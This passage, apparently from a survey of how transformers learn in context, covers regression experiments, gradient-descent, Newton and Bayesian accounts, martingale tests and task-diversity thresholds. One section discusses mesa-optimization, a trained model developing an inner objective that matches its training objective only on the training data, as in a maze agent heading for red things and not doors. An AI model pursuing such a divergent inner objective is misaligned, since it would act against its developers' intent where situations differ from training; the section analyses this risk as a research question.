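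These comparisons use only the network's predictions. To examine its internal activations, researchers freeze the trained network and train a small second model, called a probe, to read a chosen quantity from them. Akyürek and colleagues looked for two quantities that a regression algorithm should compute. The sum of each input multiplied by its label became readable around layer 7, and the least-squares coefficients around layer 12, which is the order in which the textbook calculation would produce them. Probes did significantly worse on a control network trained on problems that all had the same coefficients, which therefore had nothing to learn from the prompt. But the successful probes were small neural networks, and linear probes did worse, so the network doesn't store these quantities in the direct form that the hand-built constructions use. A probe also shows only that information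 is present, and the network might make its predictions without using it.

### Different depths, different algorithms

Akyürek and colleagues trained transformers of different sizes on regression problems with eight coefficients. One-layer networks were closest to a single step of gradient descent, but the match was poor. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched least squares. When there were too few examples to determine the coefficients, the largest networks also used the smallest coefficients that fit, as least squares does.

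Width also affected the results. Solutions close to ridge regression appeared once the vectors held about 16 numbers for problems with eight coefficients, and 32 for problems with 16. The hand-built ridge construction has to store a whole matrix, which has 64 entries in the first case and 256 in the second, so the trained models evidently used a more compact method.

The algorithm that best matched the transformer also changed with the noise in the data. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ and the coefficients have variance $\tau^2$, the ridge penalty that gives the lowest average error is $\sigma^2/\tau^2$. In every setting Akyürek and colleagues tried, this penalty also gave the closest match to the transformer's predictions. A Bayesian forecaster who knew both variances would make the same predictions as ridge regression with this penalty, so the result supports the Bayesian account at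 least as well as it supports gradient descent.

The same training objective thus leads to different algorithms, including gradient descent, depending on how much computation the network can do and what data it sees.

### From one linear layer to GD++

The best evidence for gradient descent comes from the simplest network, a single layer of linear attention. Von Oswald and colleagues trained one on regression prompts with ten examples and ten coefficients, then compared it with one step of gradient descent at the learning rate that worked best across 10,000 tasks. The two made almost identical predictions, and the sensitivities of those predictions to the input had a cosine similarity of almost 1.

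After a correction for scale, the trained weights also matched the hand-built ones, and a layer whose weights were the average of the two sets had the same error as either. When the inputs covered a wider range than in training, the trained layer's error rose as steeply as that of gradient descent, because both used a learning rate suited to the old range.

The match did not survive in deeper networks. Transformers with two or five layers of linear attention did better than the same number of plain gradient steps, and their sensitivities drifted away from those of gradient descent during training. Von Oswald and colleagues found a better description in a variant that they named GD++. Besides taking a gradient step, each layer also changes the inputs:

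$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma X^\top X)\,x_j$$

Here the rows of $X$ are the inputs, as before, and $\gamma$ is a number to be tuned. The change shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most. Suppose $X^\top X$ has 10 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the loss curves ten times more sharply in one direction than in the other. With $\gamma = 0.05$, the two entries become $10 \times 0.5^2 = 2.5$ and $1 \times 0.95^2 \approx 0.9$. The ratio falls from 10 to about 2.8, so a step in the next layer can make good progress in both directions.

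GD++ matched the deeper networks almost perfectly, though matching the five-layer network required a separate learning rate and $\gamma$ for each layer. The weight comparison was also less convincing for that network, because averaging its trained and hand-built weights increased the error.

### The case for Newton's method

Fu and colleagues argue that deep transformers use a second-order method, which takes the curvature of the loss into account, like Newton's method. They trained the same kind of 12-layer softmax transformer as Garg and colleagues, then froze it and retrained only the readout, separately for each layer, to get the network's provisional prediction at each depth.

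Between layers 3 and 9, each layer of the trained transformer improved the prediction about as much as three iterations of Newton's method. Gradient descent would need exponentially more steps to match each successive layer. In the doubling example from the previous section, three Newton iterations that start with half of the error remaining equal seven gradient steps, and the next three equal another 56. Some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps.

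Fu and colleagues also tested harder problems, in which half of the input directions had 100 times the variance of the other half. They chose the directions at random for each prompt, so a fixed correction stored in the weights couldn't help. The transformer still matched the result of 21 iterations of Newton's method, the same number as on easy problems. Gradient descent needed 2,000 steps, far more than 12 layers could carry out.

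This is strong evidence against plain gradient descent, but weaker evidence for Newton's method in particular. The trained networks seem to need fewer layers than the known constructions. Fu and colleagues' proof uses one layer per iteration, and the construction in *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) needs two layers of linear attention per iteration. A trained layer that makes as much progress as three iterations must work differently from both. Fu and colleagues also found a similar match with BFGS, another fast method that estimates curvature, and claim only that transformers approximate some second-order method.

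The gradient descent and Newton explanations overlap. GD++ also corrects for curvature, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge later work by Vladymyrov and others in which a variant of gradient descent imitates Newton's method and converges at a similar rate. Both sides agree that deep transformers outperform plain gradient descent by reshaping the problem as they process it. The correction adapts to each prompt, which a single layer with a fixed step size can't do, and this matters more for generality than whether the result is called improved gradient descent or approximate Newton.

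### What a critic made of this

The Alignment Forum critic cited at the end of the previous section accepts the result for one linear layer and calls it a cool finding, but thinks linearity makes it nearly inevitable. One gradient step on a linear model is a simple operation of the kind linear attention computes, so there are few other ways for a layer to do well on the task. The critic had also tried linear attention in self-driving cars, where it failed even on toy problems, and was wary of applying conclusions about it to the softmax attention that real models use.

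In the more realistic networks, the sensitivities never quite reached a cosine similarity of 1 with gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues report that the match was worse with softmax, even after some design changes. The critic was also suspicious of GD++, because its extra parameters make it easier to fit, and wondered why it appeared only in networks with more than one layer.

GD++ reshapes the inputs for the next layer to use, so it gives no benefit in a single-layer network, which resolves the last puzzle. The broader doubt about the match with plain gradient descent was still justified, and experiments by Fu and colleagues support it for deep softmax networks.

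The critic's most important objection is that researchers trained the regression networks specifically to learn from examples, whereas GPT-3 gained that ability as a by-product of its training. The tasks also differ. A prompt that lists countries with their capitals and ends with Germany mainly requires the model to recognize the task, while the answer to a regression prompt has to come from the examples. It isn't obvious how to write the question about Germany as a problem for gradient descent.

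### An inner learner from next-token prediction

von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, take up the objection about training. They concede that their earlier training regime "forced" the networks to learn in context. In the new experiments, transformers only predict the next item in a sequence, as language models do, although the sequences are still artificial.

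In the simplest case, each sequence has its own hidden matrix, which multiplies each item to produce the next. With single numbers, a sequence might be 1, 2, 4, 8, where the rule is doubling. Each adjacent pair serves as a training example (1 leads to 2, 2 leads to 4, and 4 leads to 8), so nobody has to label the data. A network that fits a linear model to these pairs can predict 16.

The trained transformers appear to do this in two stages. The first layer combines each item with the one before it, which creates the pairs. Probes could read the previous item almost perfectly from that layer's output. When the researchers hid part of the system's state, so that one previous item was no longer enough, the layer used items from further back. Later layers fit a model to the pairs. A single linear attention layer that received ready-made pairs again performed almost exactly one gradient step.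 In a deeper linear network, 16 numbers per attention head were enough to describe what had been 3,200 weights.

The study also answers part of the objection about softmax. In standard seven-layer transformers, the researchers replaced one softmax attention layer at a time with a linear layer trained to imitate it. When the items had enough entries, replacing any layer after the first barely changed the error. The first layer could not be replaced this way, because copying an item needs the sharp selection that softmax provides. The results also count against simple retrieval as the explanation in these networks, because looking up similar past items depends on softmax in the later layers too. Retrieval also becomes less accurate as the items gain entries, while fitting a linear model stays accurate.

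As the context grew longer, transformers with three and seven layers improved almost exactly as three and seven steps of a theoretical algorithm did. Like GD++, this algorithm repeatedly improves the conditioning of the problem. The researchers tuned its settings for the best performance, not to imitate the transformer, which partly answers the complaint about adjustable settings. They also designed an attention layer that solves the least-squares problem outright. A network with one softmax layer followed by this new layer outperformed all the other networks, as one would expect if the ordinary layers were slowly approximating the same solution.

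Although the networks had trained only on sequences, their predictions on ordinary regression prompts of inputs and labels also improved as the number of examples grew. They were less accurate than they could have been because the first layer pairs every item with its predecessor, including items that don't belong together. If the prompt contains the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), the network receives 1, 2, 2, 4 and forms three pairs: 1 leads to 2, 2 leads to 2, and 2 leads to 4. The middle pair wrongly joins the first example's label to the second example's input. The best fit to all three pairs has a coefficient of 14/9, so the prediction for an input of 3 is about 4.7 instead of 6. Prompt tuning and prefix tuning, which train a few added vectors and leave the network unchanged, improved the results.

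By the standard of the four tests, this is better evidence of a general learner than anything in the original regression experiments, because the networks applied one learned procedure to a format they had never seen. But both kinds of task amount to fitting a linear model, so the networks didn't have to learn a different type of relationship. In an earlier workshop version, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues suggested that such inner optimization explains the strong performance of transformers in general. Their 2024 revision limits the explanation to the settings they studied, so it doesn't answer the critic's doubts about GPT.

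### Is this a mesa-optimizer?

That study's title borrows a term from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper calls a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented explicitly inside it. Behavior alone doesn't make a system an optimizer. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but the person who designed it did the optimizing. When a trained model meets this definition, the objective of its internal search is called its mesa-objective.

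"Risks from Learned Optimization" describes the risk that the mesa-objective agrees with the training objective only on the training data. Its example is an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent might learn to head for doors or for red things, and nobody could tell which until it encountered a blue door.

Hubinger and colleagues also exclude systems whose assigned task is optimization. On that reading, the networks of Garg and colleagues are a poor example of mesa-optimization, because they were trained to learn from examples. The sequence predictors are a better example, since they were trained to predict and an inner learner emerged because it helped them do so.

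It is less clear whether the inner learner searches. Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms as optimizers because they search through possible parameters, and a network that runs gradient descent improves a set of coefficients layer by layer. But in the hand-built versions, no layer computes the loss or compares two candidates. The weights contain a formula for the next correction, and the objective is only implicit in that formula. Least squares can even be solved with one fixed calculation, without any trial solutions.

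Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019), a response to Hubinger and colleagues, distinguishes two things that people call "optimizers". A selection process, or search, can try many options, get feedback on each and deliver only the final choice. A control process, such as a thermostat or a heat-seeking missile, gets one path through the world, and each action affects what it can do next. A chess program does both, since it searches through many moves to choose one in a game it can't replay. Demski thinks the mesa-optimizer definition covers only selection and so leaves out powerful controllers, including ones that might be dangerous. He regards the two categories as loose clusters and says he is somewhat confused about where the line falls.

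By this distinction, a transformer that refines its coefficients over several layers is a weak case of selection. Demski counts gradient descent as search, even though it evaluates only small changes to its current option. A transformer that applies a fixed least-squares formula is more like Demski's guided missile, which may calculate its course from explicit formulas without searching. Neither transformer exerts much control, because its predictions don't change the regression problem.

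So "mesa-optimizer" is a defensible name for the sequence predictors in the sense that training produced an inner process that reduces an error, but it misleads if it suggests a system with goals in the world, because the inner objective is only to fit the numbers in the prompt. A commenter on the forum post *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* similarly suggests that some inner searches are probably benign, such as an algorithm updating its estimates of which option gives the highest reward.

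Fitting every neighboring pair is the right inner objective for the training sequences but not for a list of regression examples, which is a small mismatch of the kind that Hubinger and colleagues describe.

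## The Bayesian account and its tests

The Bayesian account offers a reason why a model trained on ordinary text should learn from examples, which the regression experiments don't explain. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposes that each document has a hidden concept that shapes what comes next. In a short biography, for instance, a name tends to lead to a nationality and then to an occupation. The text never states this pattern, but a model that infers it from the first few sentences predicts the rest better.

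The model then applies the same ability to prompts. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3's most likely continuation of "Marie Curie was" is "Polish". The Stanford AI Lab blog describes this as locating a concept, which is close to what Pan and colleagues call task recognition. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) notes that the hidden variable can be anything from a writing style to the coefficients of a regression problem, as long as the context reveals something about it and knowing it helps prediction.

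If the possible hidden tasks form a list, the ideal forecast is

$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\text{task}} p(\text{output} \mid \text{task}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{task} \mid \text{prompt})$$

Statisticians call this the posterior predictive. The sum weights the forecast under each task by the probability of that task given the prompt. By Bayes' rule, that probability is proportional to the task's prior (how common it was before the prompt) multiplied by the probability of the prompt under that task.

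### Two candidate tasks

Suppose a prompt pairs emigrants with countries. In the training text, 90% of such lists give the country of citizenship and 10% the country of birth. Every example in the prompt happens to show the country of birth. That answer has a probability of 0.8 in a list of birthplaces and 0.2 in a list of citizenships, so each example favors the birthplace task by four to one. The odds start at 1 to 9 and each example multiplies them by four:

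| Examples | Odds of birthplace task | Its probability | Forecast that the next answer is the country of birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 9 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 4 : 9 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 16 : 9 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 64 : 9 | 0.88 | 0.73 |

The last column is the average of 0.8 and 0.2, weighted by the task probabilities. It can't go above 0.8, so after a handful of examples the model has almost nothing left to gain. Rare tasks take only a little longer, unless their prior is zero, in which case they never become the most probable. A task with a prior of one in a million becomes the most probable after ten such examples, because $4^{10}$ is slightly more than a million.

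A network can arrive at these forecasts without representing tasks. Among all the training lists that open with the same two examples, 58% continue with a country of birth, and the usual training loss is lowest when the model's probability matches that share. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) make the general point in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* that a next-token predictor with unlimited data, enough capacity and perfect training becomes the posterior predictive of its training distribution. The data and the loss therefore make the Bayesian forecast the target for any architecture. This does not establish how close real networks get to that target, or what they do with prompts unlike their training text.

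### The GINC experiment

Few-shot prompts differ from training text because they join separate examples in unnatural ways. In a real biography, for instance, "German" rarely comes right before "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues prove that a model which fits its training distribution perfectly can still infer the right concept from such a prompt. As examples accumulate, its predictions approach the best possible ones if each example adds more information about the concept than the unnatural joins take away. Longer examples help, and both the inputs and the labels provide information about the concept. The proof assumes that the prompt's concept appears in the training distribution.

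To test this, Xie and colleagues generated a small artificial dataset called GINC. Its documents come from five hidden Markov models, one for each concept. Each model moves randomly between hidden states and emits a token at each one, and the concept determines the probability of each move. The training set has 1,000 documents totaling about 10 million tokens. A test prompt joins up to 64 short sequences from one concept, and the network has to predict the last token of a final sequence.

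Accuracy rose with the number of examples and with their length. With 64 examples of ten tokens each and a vocabulary of 50 tokens, the results were:

| Network | Weights | Loss on held-out text | Accuracy in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 29 million | 1.50 | 60% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 85 million | 1.33 | 81% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 115 million | 1.33 | 85% |
| LSTM | 28 million | 1.35 | 96% |

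The LSTM, a recurrent network without attention, beat every transformer. This fits an account in which the training data produces in-context learning, and it shows that such learning doesn't require attention, at least on data like this. Xie and colleagues suggest that LSTMs may do well here because they resemble hidden Markov models. The two larger transformers predict ordinary text equally well, but the deeper one appears to be slightly better at in-context learning. A theory that assumes a perfect fit to the text can't explain such a difference.

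Three changes to the data made in-context learning fail. In one, the training text had a single concept, which left nothing to infer. In another, the tokens followed each other at random, so the training text contained every possible transition but no concepts. In the third, the training text was unchanged but the prompts came from five new concepts. This last failure matters most for generality, because the network could select among the five concepts in its training text, but more examples didn't help it learn new ones.

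### Ridge regression as Bayesian inference

With a different prior, the same formula gives a familiar learning algorithm. Suppose the regression coefficients $w$ come from a bell curve centered on zero with variance $\tau^2$, and the labels contain bell-curve noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Bayes' rule then gives

$$p(w \mid \text{examples}) \;\propto\; \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i (y_i - w\cdot x_i)^2\Big)\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert w\rVert^2}{2\tau^2}\Big)$$

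The most probable $w$ is the one that minimizes

$$\sum_i (y_i - w\cdot x_i)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

This is ridge regression with a penalty of $\sigma^2/\tau^2$. The posterior is a bell curve, so its peak is also its average, and averaging over all possible coefficients gives the same prediction as ridge regression.

With both variances set to 1, this is the earlier ridge example, where the prediction for an input of 3 was 5.0. The Bayesian calculation also gives the uncertainty of that prediction. The coefficient has a variance of 1/6, so the prediction has a variance of $3^2/6 = 1.5$.

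The Bayesian and algorithmic accounts can therefore both be true of the same network, since the first describes what the network computes and the second describes how. A transformer could reach the ridge regression answer by updating a matrix inverse one example at a time, by Newton's method or by many gradient steps, so evidence that a network is nearly Bayesian isn't evidence for or against gradient descent. The two accounts imply different outputs when the algorithm can't reach the Bayesian answer, as when a shallow network has too few layers to finish a badly conditioned problem.

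Matching predictions don't establish which prior a network uses. Aswadi and colleagues give a case with two coefficients and a single example, whose input is (1, 1) and whose label is 1. Under a bell-curve prior, the average coefficients are (0.5, 0.5). Another prior, which favors coefficients near zero, gives the same average but makes it likely that one coefficient is near 1 and the other near 0. For the input (1, −1), the average prediction is 0 under both priors, although under the second the label is probably near 1 or −1.

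Aswadi and colleagues get around this by having a network continue a sequence many times and working out which hidden task each long continuation implies. They trained a small transformer on coin flips in which every bias was equally likely. When the prompt contained 5 ones and 27 zeros, the continuations implied a distribution of biases close to the exact Bayesian posterior. When the prompt was empty, the continuations implied the uniform prior. This is better evidence of Bayesian updating than accurate predictions alone, though the network had trained on exactly this problem.

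### Recognition and learning in one model

*Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (Lin and Lee, 2024) combines separate concepts, which allow only recognition, with a bell curve over coefficients, which allows learning. It assumes that training tasks form groups, each a bell curve around its own center. The prompt changes the weight of each group in the ideal forecast and shifts each group's center towards the coefficients that fit the examples. Reweighting produces what Lin and Lee call task retrieval, or task recognition in Pan and colleagues' terms, and shifting produces task learning.

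Suppose half the training tasks have coefficients near 1 and half near −1, with a variance of 0.01 within each group and label noise of variance 1. A new prompt uses a coefficient of 2, and every example has an input of 1 and a label of 2. After $k$ examples, a group that started at $c$ has its center at

$$\frac{c + 0.02k}{1 + 0.01k}$$

One example puts about 98% of the weight on the group near 1 but moves that group's center only to 1.01. The center reaches 1.5 after 100 examples and 1.91 after 1,000. Recognition is fast because the groups are far apart, while learning is slow because the groups are so tight that a coefficient of 2 seems very unlikely.

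Lin and Lee looked for this sequence in GPT-4 by giving it examples of addition with a consistent bias. They scored its answers against both ordinary addition and the biased rule:

| Examples | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error against ordinary addition | 75% | 36% | 34% | 49% | 79% | 85% |
| Error against the biased rule | 100% | 98% | 96% | 61% | 24% | 17% |

With one or two examples, GPT-4 mostly did ordinary addition. By eight, it had largely switched to the rule in the prompt. The model of groups predicts this switch, although the new rule is a small change to a very familiar one. Lin and Lee also gave randomly labeled examples to several open models, such as Mistral 7B. An earlier study had found that up to 32 such examples did almost no harm. With more examples the error rose, as expected once a model starts to fit the labels it sees.

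The model of groups may also explain why GPT-3 did worse with one example than with none on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. GPT-3 scored 76% with no examples, 73% with one and 86% with several. Lin and Lee suggest that a few examples can lead a model to use the wrong skill before learning corrects the mistake. When they showed GPT-3.5 the question "What is the color of apple?" with its Korean translation and then asked it about a banana, it answered in Korean that bananas are yellow instead of translating the question. Xie and colleagues found a similar dip in some versions of GINC and attributed it to the distracting format of the prompt. Both explanations are plausible, and the LAMBADA scores don't show which is right.

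### The martingale test

If language models really do Bayesian inference, their forecasts should be consistent in ways that researchers can check without knowing the prior. Suppose a coin of unknown bias has come up heads 7 times in 10, and every bias was equally likely beforehand. The Bayesian probability of heads on the next flip is 8/12, or 2/3. Now let the forecaster invent the next flip from its own forecast. With probability 2/3 it invents heads, and its forecast rises to 9/13. Otherwise it invents tails, and its forecast falls to 8/13. The average is

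$$\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{9}{13} + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{8}{13} = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

On average the forecast doesn't move, because invented data contains no information about the coin. This is the martingale property. In general, after $n$ observations, the forecast for the next one must equal the forecast for any later one:

$$p(z_{n+1} = z \mid z_{1:n}) = p(z_{n+k} = z \mid z_{1:n})$$

Exact Bayesian prediction has this property whenever the data is exchangeable, meaning that the order of the observations doesn't affect their probability. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) uses the example of a drug trial to explain why the property matters. A company has results for 50 of 100 patients and uses a language model to fill in the rest. If the model's forecasts drift as it reads its own output, the company's decision will depend on made-up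 results.

Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though not every model on every task. They used coin flips, numbers from a bell curve and short texts about symptoms and diseases. Given 50 coin flips in the prompt, most models passed when they generated 25 more, with GPT-4 the main exception, but failures were more common when they generated 100 more. On bell-curve numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test, and GPT-3.5 deviated from the Bayesian reference in other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on the medical texts. In some models, uncertainty also shrank more slowly with extra data than a Bayesian forecaster's would. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

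That conclusion holds for exact Bayesian inference over exchangeable data, and the failures on numbers drawn from a bell curve are hard to dismiss as small errors. The long coin sequences are weaker evidence because, as Falck and colleagues acknowledge, small errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of error at each step will make at least one error in 63% of 100-step runs.

Another problem is that the test assumes order doesn't matter, while a model trained on web text has seen many sequences in which it does, such as price histories and diaries. A perfect Bayesian with that experience would give some probability to trends, even in a list of coin flips, so its forecasts could drift. Falck and colleagues suspect that further training to follow instructions explains why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse on coin flips than the largest GPT-3, since the Bayesian argument applies only to next-token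 prediction.

### How much the violations cost

In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, a reply first posted in July 2025, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2026) accept that transformers aren't exact Bayesian forecasters and ask how many bits of prediction loss this adds. For example, if the right probability is 0.5 and a model gives 0.6 after reading the examples in one order and 0.4 after reading them in the other, the average is exactly right, but using either order alone adds about 0.03 bits of loss per prediction. Chlon and colleagues prove that the extra loss is always the sum of the loss from the order-averaged forecast's error and the loss from using a single order.

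They then measured how far Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion weights fell short of the Bayesian forecast. With 256 coin flips in the prompt, the models lost 0.020 and 0.011 bits per prediction, respectively. With four possible symbols instead of two, the losses were 0.039 and 0.022 bits. These losses are small, but with 256 observations any sensible method would give nearly the same forecast.

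Short prompts are more informative because, after four observations of four possible symbols, a forecaster that used only the observed frequencies would nearly always give some symbol zero probability. The 7-billion-weight model gave unseen symbols some probability, and its forecasts were 0.76 bits closer to the Bayesian ones than to the observed frequencies. However, this figure uses forecasts averaged over many orders of the observations, which ordinary users never compute. The model also matched the Bayesian forecasts less closely in regression, where it still lost 0.13 bits with 100 examples of one input and 0.32 bits with two inputs.

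Chlon and colleagues traced the order effects to positional encoding, the part of a transformer that gives it each token's position. Small transformers trained without it were almost unaffected by order. In the smaller Qwen model, restarting the position count at each example cut the order effects about 21-fold on a Bayesian prediction task. But on a task where the first example had a special role, the same change raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66. Sensitivity to order is therefore worth keeping in a general language model, since some tasks depend on order.

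They also found the part of the model's activations that tracked the counts of zeros and ones, and copied it from one prompt into another. This moved the second prompt's forecast more than 85% of the way to the first's, while copying random parts had no such effect. A Bayesian forecaster for coin flips needs only these counts, so this is good evidence that the model uses the right information, but a forecaster that used raw frequencies would need them too.

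Chlon and colleagues don't overturn the martingale results, because they measured single forecasts from given data, whereas Falck and colleagues fed models their own output, where small errors can build up. Neither group's results cover current frontier models.

### Bayes gap and posterior variance

Another way to measure the distance from Bayesian prediction is to split the error in two. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, use the identity

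$$\text{expected squared error} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(M - M_{\text{Bayes}})^2\big]}_{\text{Bayes gap}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(f(x)\mid\text{examples})\big]}_{\text{posterior variance}}$$

where $M$ is the network's prediction, $M_{\text{Bayes}}$ is the ideal one and $f(x)$ is the true value. In the ridge example, the ideal prediction was 5.0 with a variance of 1.5. A network that predicted 5.4 would have a Bayes gap of $0.4^2 = 0.16$ and a total expected error of 1.66. More pretraining could remove the 0.16, but only more examples in the prompt could reduce the 1.5.

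Wakayama and Suzuki prove a bound on the Bayes gap that shrinks as the number of training prompts and their length increase. They also show that when training mixes several types of task, uncertainty about the type vanishes exponentially fast. The remaining error is then no larger than the lowest achievable worst-case error for that type. If the inputs shift after training, the Bayes gap can grow in proportion to the size of the shift. In experiments with a mixture of linear and nonlinear functions, a transformer like GPT-2 closely followed the ideal Bayesian prediction. After a few examples, it did about as well as a Bayesian predictor that knew the type in advance.

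The paper's title overstates what the identity shows. The same split holds for any predictor with bounded outputs, including one that ignores the prompt, which would have a large Bayes gap. The bound on the gap is more informative, but it applies to a simplified transformer that gives every example equal attention, and it assumes that training finds the best weights. The test tasks also come from the same mixture as the training tasks. So the results support the idea that pretraining pushes networks towards Bayesian prediction on familiar kinds of task, but don't show what happens on unfamiliar ones.

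### Drift that settles

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the martingale test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same question many times in a row, with its earlier answers still in the prompt. The probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the list of answers with five the model had given independently removed most of the drift, as did fine-tuning the model to make its early forecasts match its later ones.

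But the forecast a model settles on can still be inaccurate. On CommonsenseQA, a set of common-sense questions, the model was right 78% of the time when asked directly. The forecast it settled on after repeated answering was right only 50% of the time, unless the list began with independent answers. Kim and colleagues note that the martingale property is necessary for Bayesian inference but doesn't guarantee well-calibrated probabilities. A forecaster that repeated its earlier answers in proportion to their frequency would pass the test without using any information about the question. So the settling shows that the violations can be temporary, but not that the model has become Bayesian.

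### How broad is the prior?

The tests suggest that language models are approximately Bayesian on simple problems, but measurably inconsistent. The prior they approximate matters more to whether they are general learners, because Bayes' rule can only move probability among tasks that already have some. A perfectly Bayesian learner with five concepts in its prior can only choose among those five. If its prior is instead a bell curve over the coefficients of a linear function, an equally Bayesian learner can learn any linear function from enough examples, but it can't learn a parabola.

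A broad prior requires little extra data. If a task has prior probability $\pi$, the Bayesian mixture gives any sequence at least $\pi$ times the probability that the task gives it. The mixture's total log loss is therefore at most $\log_2(1/\pi)$ bits higher than that of a forecaster that knew the task from the start, however long the sequence is. For a task with a prior of one in a million, that is about 20 bits, or ten of the four-to-one examples at 2 bits each.

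A prior could in principle cover every pattern that a computer program can generate, with more weight on shorter programs. Predicting with this prior would be close to universal prediction, and some researchers have trained networks to approximate it. But the exact average over all programs is impossible to compute, and a transformer has a fixed number of layers in which to approximate even a much smaller average.

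A broad prior would help with most of the four tests for a general learner. It wouldn't settle whether a network uses a single mechanism, because the network could approximate Bayes' rule with a separate procedure for each family of tasks.

Training normally fixes the prior in the weights. In *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026) supplied part of it through the prompt instead. Their network reads 20 other datasets of 50 examples each before it reads the target task's examples. The hidden coefficients of these datasets come from the same prior as the target's. In training, the average coefficient varied between −8 and 8 from prompt to prompt. On new prompts in this range, the network nearly matched the predictions of a Bayesian method that knew the true average.

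This moves the problem up a level, because the weights still contain a prior over priors. Yet the network also handled averages outside the training range. When target examples were scarce, it handled them better than a Bayesian method whose prior covered only the training range and so gave those averages zero probability. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the network extrapolates. If so, its effective prior was broader than its training distribution, and fitting that distribution perfectly would have made it less general. Other networks also depart from the ideal forecast for their training data as if their prior were broader, depending on how many different tasks the data contains.

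## How training data decides between recall and learning

In the regression experiments of Garg and colleagues, every training prompt had its own function, so remembering old functions helped little. Much real training data repeats itself, so a network can lower its error either by recalling stored tasks or by learning each one from the examples in the prompt. Both strategies do well on familiar tasks, but recall does worse on new ones, so researchers distinguish them by controlling which tasks a network trains on and then testing it on others.

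For a transformer trained on linear regression, a problem with unseen coefficients is a new task from a familiar family, while fitting a sine wave is a new kind of task. Transformers have done well on new tasks from a familiar family when their training was varied enough, but much worse on new kinds of task.

### Two reference predictors

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on linear regression tasks from a fixed pool. Each task was a list of eight coefficients drawn from a normal distribution, and each prompt held up to 16 noisy examples of one task. They sampled new inputs and noise for every prompt, so only the tasks repeated.

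They compared each network with two ideal predictors. The memorizing predictor assumes that the task is one of those in the training pool. It averages their coefficients, giving more weight to tasks that fit the examples:

$$\hat{w} = \frac{\sum_m e^{-S_m/2\sigma^2}\, w_m}{\sum_m e^{-S_m/2\sigma^2}}$$

Here $w_m$ is the $m$-th training task, $S_m$ is the sum of its squared errors on the examples, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, which was 0.25. The generalizing predictor allows for any coefficients drawn from the bell curve, which makes it ridge regression with a penalty of 0.25.

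Suppose there is one coefficient and the pool contains only the tasks $w = 1$ and $w = -1$. The prompt contains the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), followed by the query 3. The squared errors add up to 5 for the first task and 45 for the second, so the memorizing predictor puts practically all its weight on $w = 1$ and predicts 3.0. More examples of doubling would not change this prediction. The generalizing predictor estimates a coefficient of 10/5.25, or 1.90, and predicts 5.7, and more examples would bring its prediction closer to 6.

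On a training task, the memorizing predictor has the advantage instead. If the task is $w = 1$ and noise makes the only example (1, 1.4), the memorizing predictor still estimates a coefficient of almost exactly 1, while ridge regression estimates 1.12. Both predictors are Bayesian and differ only in their priors. The memorizing predictor has the lowest possible training loss, so a network that fitted its training data perfectly would match it and fail on new tasks.

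### The task diversity threshold

With up to about 64 tasks in the pool, the networks of Raventós and colleagues matched the memorizing predictor. With more tasks, their predictions moved away from it and towards those of ridge regression. The networks became much better than the memorizing predictor on new tasks and slightly worse on the training tasks.

This might only mean that the networks needed more time to memorize a larger pool. Raventós and colleagues tested this by doubling and quadrupling the number of training prompts while keeping each pool the same. With smaller pools, the extra training made the networks more like the memorizing predictor. The effect reversed somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, a point called the task diversity threshold. Above it, extra training brought the networks closer to ridge regression. Even before the increase, a network with 32,768 tasks had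 trained on about 3,900 prompts per task, so it had plenty of opportunity to learn them individually.

At the threshold, the memorizing predictor still did much worse than ridge regression on new tasks, so the training tasks didn't cover the space densely enough for recall to be good enough. Raventós and colleagues also tested the network on tasks halfway between pairs of training tasks. It did as badly as the memorizing predictor when the pool had 32 tasks, but as well as ridge regression when the pool had 32,768. They then replaced each task stored in the memorizing predictor with a small bell curve of the best possible width. The resulting predictor still did worse than the network, so the network wasn't using a blurred memory of the pool either.

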